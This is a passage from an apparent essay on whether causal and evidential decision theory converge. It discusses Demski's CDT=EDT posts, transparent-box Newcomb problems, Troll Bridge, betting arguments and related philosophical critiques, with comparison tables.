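In XOR Blackmail, an exploring agent might still take either action after it sees the letter, but *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observation rules out one action. Both boxes are transparent, and the small one holds $100. The predictor perfectly simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor puts $1,000 in the real large box. Otherwise, it leaves that box empty.

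Suppose the real agent finds both boxes full. The simulated agent must have one-boxed, and the simulation is perfect, so the real agent will one-box too. Exploration makes no difference, because the simulated agent explores whenever the real one would. Two-boxing therefore has probability zero given what the agent sees, and edt(two-box) is undefined. Physical CDT still values two-boxing at $1,100 and one-boxing at $1,000, so it recommends two-boxing. But an agent that would two-box on seeing both boxes full finds the large box empty and leaves with $100.

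Infinitesimal probabilities and Taylor's limits give every action a small chance of occurring, but they do not give a useful value for edt(two-box). Because the simulation is perfect, the agent never two-boxes in front of two full boxes, however it explores.

This difficulty does not arise when the predictor is imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor that is 99% accurate, with $1,000 in the small box and $1,000,000 in the large one when it is full. An agent that sees both boxes full learns nothing more about their contents from its own action. Both theories therefore value two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. Both recommend two-boxing, and agents that follow either theory usually find the large box empty.

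With a perfect predictor, a logical inductor's early bets can determine what its agent does. If a wealthy trader bets that two-boxing in front of full boxes would be disastrous, the agent one-boxes and collects $1,000 each time, so nothing ever tests the bet. If the trader bets that two-boxing would be wonderful, the agent two-boxes by default and sees full boxes only when it is about to explore by one-boxing.

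In both cases, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the agent will one-box whenever it sees two full boxes. This forecast is correct in every round where the real agent sees them, but it is a strange belief for an agent disposed to two-box. Under the 95% exploration rule, the same certainty would force the agent to two-box. After a limited number of rounds with full boxes, such an agent always finds the large box empty.

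This example did more than XOR Blackmail to change Demski's mind. He thought the agent should expect two-boxing to prevent it from ever facing full boxes in the real world. The agent cannot learn this by conditioning on its action or by exploring. The difficulty disappears if the agent thinks it may be in the simulation, because seeing full boxes then no longer makes it certain of what it will do.

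### The remaining cases

The table compares physical CDT with EDT for agents that know their own strategies and explore where they can. The Troll Bridge row is for a CDT agent whose causal expectations can differ from its conditional ones.

| Problem | What the predictor foresees | Assumption that fails | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The strategy only | None | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
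| Newcomb's problem | The action, including the draw | Implementability | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | No predictor, but the copy repeats the draw | Implementability | Defects | Cooperates |
| Death in Damascus | The action, including the draw | Implementability | Stays 50.05% of the time | Stays |
| Death in Damascus with Mount Olympus | The action, including the draw | Implementability | Goes to one of the cities | Climbs |
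| XOR Blackmail | The strategy only | None | Refuses | Refuses |
| XOR Blackmail | The action, including the draw | Implementability | Refuses | Pays |
| Smoking lesion with slips | No predictor, but the lesion causes slips | Implementability | Smokes | Abstains |
| Troll Bridge | The agent's reason for crossing | Implementability, since a fault in the agent's logic can make it cross | Crosses | Stays off |
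| Transparent boxes, both full | The action, 99% of the time | None that matters, since the agent sees the contents | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Transparent boxes, both full | The action, every time | Exploration, since two-boxing has probability zero | Two-boxes | Undefined for two-boxing |

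## Would convergence settle the dispute between the two theories?

Convergence would not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. If a supporter of the thesis could explain away every remaining disagreement, the two theories would assign the same values to the actions of any agent that met the thesis's conditions. But many agents, including people, do not meet those conditions, and equal values would not determine which calculation an agent should rely on.

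### Which theory is the special case?

Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT*, defends EDT without relying on unusual cases. An agent that can go left or right will do one or the other. If it goes left, it should expect the outcomes it considers likely given that it goes left, and the same holds for going right. It is therefore choosing between two conditional distributions over outcomes, and it should pick the better one. The agent never expects to get the distribution that would follow from an outside intervention on its action, so Christiano sees no reason for that distribution to affect the choice.

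A causalist will deny that choosing between actions is the same as choosing between conditional distributions. In Newcomb's problem, the two distributions differ mainly in what the opaque box contains, and causalists hold that the choice has no effect on that. The argument is a clear case for EDT, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who starts from the causalist's premise.

Christiano regards CDT as the special case of EDT in which an action carries no information about anything it does not influence. Someone who has read the weather forecast, for example, learns nothing more about the rain from their decision to take an umbrella. Some philosophers think every deliberating agent should regard its actions as carrying no information about the past. Schwarz points out that EDT would then give the same advice as CDT in Newcomb's problem. This too would be a kind of convergence, but one in which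 evidentialists change their advice.

Demski prefers to describe EDT as a special case of CDT, and Troll Bridge later gave him another reason to. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he traces EDT to an "inferential theory", in which an agent works out the consequences of an action by adding the action to what it knows. An agent that uses probabilities conditions on the action, and one that uses proofs adds it as an axiom. Demski thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong, because the Troll Bridge proof defeats almost any version of it.

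That reason applies only to agents that become certain of whatever they prove. In the comments on the post, Demski accepted that other learning agents might handle Troll Bridge well, and he did not think he could name a problem where they would do badly. He still expected a highly capable agent to use logical reasoning internally, even if its learning rule did not involve any. For agents that never treat a proof as final, the choice between the two descriptions matters mostly for actions of probability zero.

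### Advice for agents that know little about themselves

Philosophers want a theory of rational choice that everyone can use, including people who don't understand their own motives. The network theorem does not cover a smoker who knows only the overall statistics about the lesion. Causalists think EDT's recommendations are worst in cases like this, so the theorem does not address their main objection.

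Demski's reply, that nothing fundamental prevents advanced AI systems from introspecting, is reasonable if the question is how to build an agent. That question may be easier to agree on. Christiano has remarked that even causalists would not recommend building an AI that follows CDT, since building one would have bad consequences. They can still hold that someone already facing the two boxes should take both.

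The reply also fits poorly with Demski's defence of the betting argument, which treats CDT as a norm for all agents. By that standard, both theories must advise the uninformed smoker too. Suppose this smoker gives smoking and abstaining equal probability. Smoking is worth −3.5 to it under CDT and −6.3 under EDT, so Demski's bookmaker can sell it a bet worth 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 beforehand. During the decision, CDT values that bet at zero. If the agent must avoid this loss without learning more about itself, its causal expectation for smoking has to fall to −6.3, which means it would have to treat smoking as if it caused cancer.

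A causalist would probably see that as a reason to distrust the betting argument. Demski could take the milder view that the smoker's loss is a sign that it lacks self-knowledge. He allows that an agent's causal and conditional expectations can rationally differ when the agent has no good way to learn, but he thinks they never differ for well-informed agents. On this view, the smoker has a reason to check whether it has an urge, but this doesn't settle what the smoker should do if it can't find out.

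### What causalists would have to give up

Physical causalists hold that a choice cannot influence what is already in the opaque box. If their causal expectations had to match their conditional ones, they would have to abandon this view whenever the predictor could foresee the choice itself. They would then one-box and give up the judgement that led many of them to CDT.

Demski uses "CDT" much more broadly, though not always consistently. In his revised betting argument, he counted timeless decision theory (TDT) as a version of CDT. TDT, a forerunner of functional decision theory, treats an agent as choosing the output of its computation, and it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yet he also wrote that CDT two-boxes in that problem. When a reader asked about this, he agreed that he had slipped back into the ordinary meaning.

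The requirement is also a problem for logical causalists. Suppose a predictor is good, but knows less about the agent's choice than the agent does. A follower of TDT would expect to one-box. But the agent's knowledge of itself screens off its action from the prediction, so its conditional expectations favour two-boxing. Demski concluded that TDT must either two-box here or be open to his Dutch book, and he called this result unfortunate. The requirement therefore changes both the physical and the logical version of CDT. The resulting theory is still causal only in that the agent keeps a second set of expectations, which it does not derive from its conditional expectations.

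### Causation from the agent's point of view

Huw Price reaches a similar conclusion without relying on exploration or on an agent's knowledge of its strategy. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. They call the first answer objectivist and the second subjectivist. CDT is usually understood as objectivist.

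Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Whatever is in the envelope, the man saves two pence by keeping quiet, but people who keep quiet get more bills.

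In 1954, Dummett called this "quasi-causation", because he held that a cause cannot come after its effect. By 1964, he was willing to speak of causing a past event, but his advice to the man stayed the same.

Price and Liu use the example to pose a dilemma for causalists, who must explain how they know that saying "Click!" does not keep bills out of the envelope. If a causalist appeals to an independent criterion, such as the rule that causes come before their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should respect that criterion when people who ignore it do better. If she instead counts something as a cause only when it is rational to use it as a means, she must decide whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can say what it causes, so she cannot use CDT to make that decision.

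Appealing to counterfactuals does not avoid this problem, because the two sides disagree about the counterfactual for the same reason they disagree about the cause. A two-boxer may say that she would have received $1,000 less if she had taken one box. A one-boxer can answer that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have put a million dollars in it.

Price and Liu compare causation with chance. If you know a coin is fair, you should normally be 50% confident that it will land heads. But suppose a reliable crystal ball shows it landing tails. David Lewis would say that the chance is still 50% and that this is an exception to the rule. Ned Hall would say that the chance itself is unusual. Both would bet on tails. Similarly, one could say that Newcomb's problem is an exception to CDT, or that causation works strangely there, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Price and Liu think the difference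 between these descriptions is only verbal. They compare the two-boxer to someone who sees tails in the crystal ball and still accepts an even bet on heads.

The comparison assumes that the one-boxer's evidence is as good a guide to action as the crystal ball, which two-boxers dispute. Price and Liu rely on the fact that one-boxers get richer. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) replies that for almost any two theories there are cases where one earns more on average. He also describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

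Price and Liu can partly avoid this reply. Their ideal evidentialist, whom they call Devi, abandons EDT's usual advice whenever a causalist can show, without relying on disputed causal claims, that following it brings no benefit. In the smoking lesion problem, people who give up smoking to avoid cancer get it as often as they would have anyway, so Devi smokes. By the same rule, she would presumably refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail, since payers do worse when all rounds are counted. But a rule that judges advice by its long-run results is no longer simply EDT, and resembles choosing a policy in advance.

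Their account also makes convergence true almost by definition. They regard causal relations as a projection of the agent's conditional beliefs, whereas Demski wants to explain why two separate sets of expectations should converge. If causal beliefs were just conditional beliefs, the two could not differ in the hypothetical case that lets Demski's agent cross the troll's bridge.

### When it is best to do nothing

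Even if the theories agree about every value, one of them may better explain where the values come from. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, considers someone whose computer works well but occasionally freezes. The owner has no technical skill and cannot estimate the probabilities precisely. It still seems clear that it is best to leave the computer alone, because doing so will not affect it and tinkering will probably make it worse.

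Vassend's formal example is a system with two parts, one hidden and one visible, each of which can be in either of two states. The system works only when both parts are in the same state. The hidden part is equally likely to be in either state and usually brings the visible part into the same one. Suppose the two match 90% of the time. Forcing the visible part into a particular state stops the hidden part from influencing it, so the system then works only 50% of the time. CDT represents doing nothing as an act that leaves the causal network unchanged.

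According to Vassend, an agent using EDT cannot hold both that doing nothing leaves the probability of success unchanged and that interfering lowers it. The agent's overall probability of success is an average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability it assigns to each action. Suppose success has probability 0.9 if the agent does nothing and 0.5 if it interferes, and the agent thinks it is 20% likely to interfere. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so learning that it will do nothing raises the probability to 0.9. There is no common cause here to condition on, which is how evidentialists often deal with unwanted correlations.

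This contradiction arises only if the agent gives interfering a positive probability. If the agent is certain that it will leave the system alone, its overall probability of success is already 0.9, and both claims are true. Vassend allows conditional probabilities for actions of probability zero, so the proof does not rule this out. For an agent that might interfere, the probability rises from 0.82 to 0.9 because the agent has learned that it will not break anything. If success is worth 1, both theories assign a value of 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.5 to interfering, so the example is compatible with the convergence thesis.

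Vassend's broader argument is a more serious problem for the thesis. If EDT only requires an agent to use conditional probabilities, however it arrived at them, as an evidentialist could reply, then the evidentialist could set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to its probability under an intervention, and EDT would always match CDT. Vassend thinks the difference between the theories would then almost disappear. Demski's broad definition of CDT has the same weakness, because one can choose counterfactuals that make CDT match EDT. Agreement between the theories is therefore informative only if the conditional and counterfactual expectations each have some independent basis.

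### A bet on the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed has devised cases in which it is hard to say what CDT should hold fixed. Suppose an agent has overwhelming evidence for S, a set of deterministic laws of nature. It must affirm or deny S, and it wants to tell the truth. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the agent should affirm S.

If S is true, the laws and the past together determine what the agent will do. Suppose that CDT holds the past fixed. For the agent to do anything else, S would have to be false. This gives:

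| What the past and S determine | If the agent affirmed S | If the agent denied S |
|---|---|---|
| It will affirm S | It would be right | It would be right |
| It will deny S | It would be wrong | It would be wrong |

Under this version of CDT, affirming and denying S are equally likely to be right, so the agent has no reason to prefer affirming S and would deny it if offered a penny to do so. Under EDT, affirming S is almost certain to be right and denying it is almost certain to be wrong.

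One remedy, proposed by Cian Dorr, is to suppose that the past would have been different while the laws stayed the same. Schwarz thinks this gives the right answer but has some drawbacks. He and others have also considered using impossible worlds, or denying that the case is a genuine decision problem. Boris Kment has developed a hybrid of CDT and EDT to deal with Ahmed's cases while keeping the causalist's answer to Newcomb's problem. He does not claim it solves other counterexamples to CDT, such as Egan's or the Frustrater.

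The case falls outside the network theorem because the past and the laws of nature determine the agent's random draws as well as its strategy. Under the law of logical causality, the two theories would agree, because the agent would have to treat the relevant facts about the past as effects of its choice. But the same would be true in Newcomb's problem when the predictor foresees the draw, and both theories would then recommend one-boxing. Someone who thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem and EDT is right about this case still has a reason to want a hybrid.

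### How Demski's view changed

Demski recalls in *CDT=EDT?* that he began in mid-2017 by examining his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality. He found reasons to reject every argument that had seemed to support CDT. By October 2018, he thought his own arguments made the thesis hard, but not impossible, to deny.

In January 2019, he explained in *CDT=EDT=UDT* why he had defended it. Strong arguments supported it if one accepted certain assumptions, he knew of few other proposals for handling logical counterfactuals, and he had wanted to settle the question and move on. He now thought he had mistaken the effects of one way of representing decisions for a general result. The behaviour of logical inductors had looked like separate evidence for it, but he came to find it curious that they seemed to reason as if the world were made of Bayesian networks.

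Demski turned to Taylor's framework, in which an agent has no memory and may be unable to tell which of several situations it is in. With one rule for assigning probabilities to these situations, CDT can follow the policy that updateless decision theory recommends. Oesterheld had found a similar result for EDT with a different rule. Demski hoped that these results would unify all three theories.

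Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out that the two theories were not equally good at coordinating an agent's choices. An example in the comments shows why. A driver comes to two junctions that look the same. Leaving the road at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who always leaves knows that any junction it reaches is the first. If it follows CDT, it treats its choice at the second junction as fixed, so it expects 0 if it drives on and 1 if it leaves. It therefore has no reason to change, although always driving on would be worth 2. Demski corrected the post and later added that he no longer endorsed its direction, though he still agreed with most of its specific observations.

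His confidence in the betting argument grew over the same period. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he was unsure how much weight such arguments deserved, because both theories are dynamically inconsistent. By the revised version of October 2020, he treated the argument as a strong constraint on causal expectations, but not as a reason to abandon them.

### What would make the expectations match?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski contrasts two versions of CDT. The permissive version allows almost any counterfactuals, provided that supposing what is true gives the actual result. Eisenstat favoured something like this until the betting argument changed his mind. The restrictive version, which Demski prefers, adds constraints under which learning would make causal and conditional expectations converge. He had not yet managed to construct those constraints.

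He used a repeated Newcomb's problem to show why the permissive version is not enough. A small box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in a large box if it expects the agent to take only the large box. Suppose the agent starts out with physical counterfactuals, thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and sets market prices for what each choice would pay.

| | Price before the choice | Price after one-boxing | Price after two-boxing |
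|---|---|---|---|
| What one-boxing would pay | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| What two-boxing would pay | $6 | $11 | $1 |

A trader that believes in logical causality expects one-boxing to pay $10 and two-boxing to pay $1. It buys a share in the first payoff for $5 and sells a share in the second for $6. If the agent one-boxes, the trader gains $5 on the first share. But the agent now believes that it would have received $11 by two-boxing, so the trader loses $5 on the second. If the agent two-boxes, the trader loses $5 on the first share and gains $5 on the second. The trader correctly predicts the result of every action the agent takes, yet it makes no money and gains no influence over the agent's beliefs.

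If the market refunded bets on the action not taken, the trader would gain $5 either way. Ordinary conditional bets are refunded this way, but their prices must also be consistent with every proof about an action's consequences, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski therefore suggested looking for conditional bets whose prices are not affected by such proofs, or for further axioms governing counterfactuals.

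Eisenstat at one point defended the permissive agent by arguing that it might believe the predictor fills the large box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, so that one-boxing for its own sake would earn nothing. No experiment could refute this belief. Demski replied that the possibility of such a predictor does not justify a learning rule that favours physical counterfactuals forever, but said he did not know whether a rule without this permanent bias would behave badly if the predictor did reward only experiments.

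Demski thought that a successful restrictive theory might be all there is to know about counterfactuals in decision theory. It would cover the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem, Troll Bridge and Death in Damascus. XOR Blackmail and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would still require updateless reasoning, and games between several agents would need their own theory. He was again treating updatelessness as a separate problem, which he had stopped doing in 2019, when he called that division very likely wrong. In his 2025 work with Hsia and Rapoport, agents have only conditional expectations, so the question of how to make two sets of expectations match doesn't arise.
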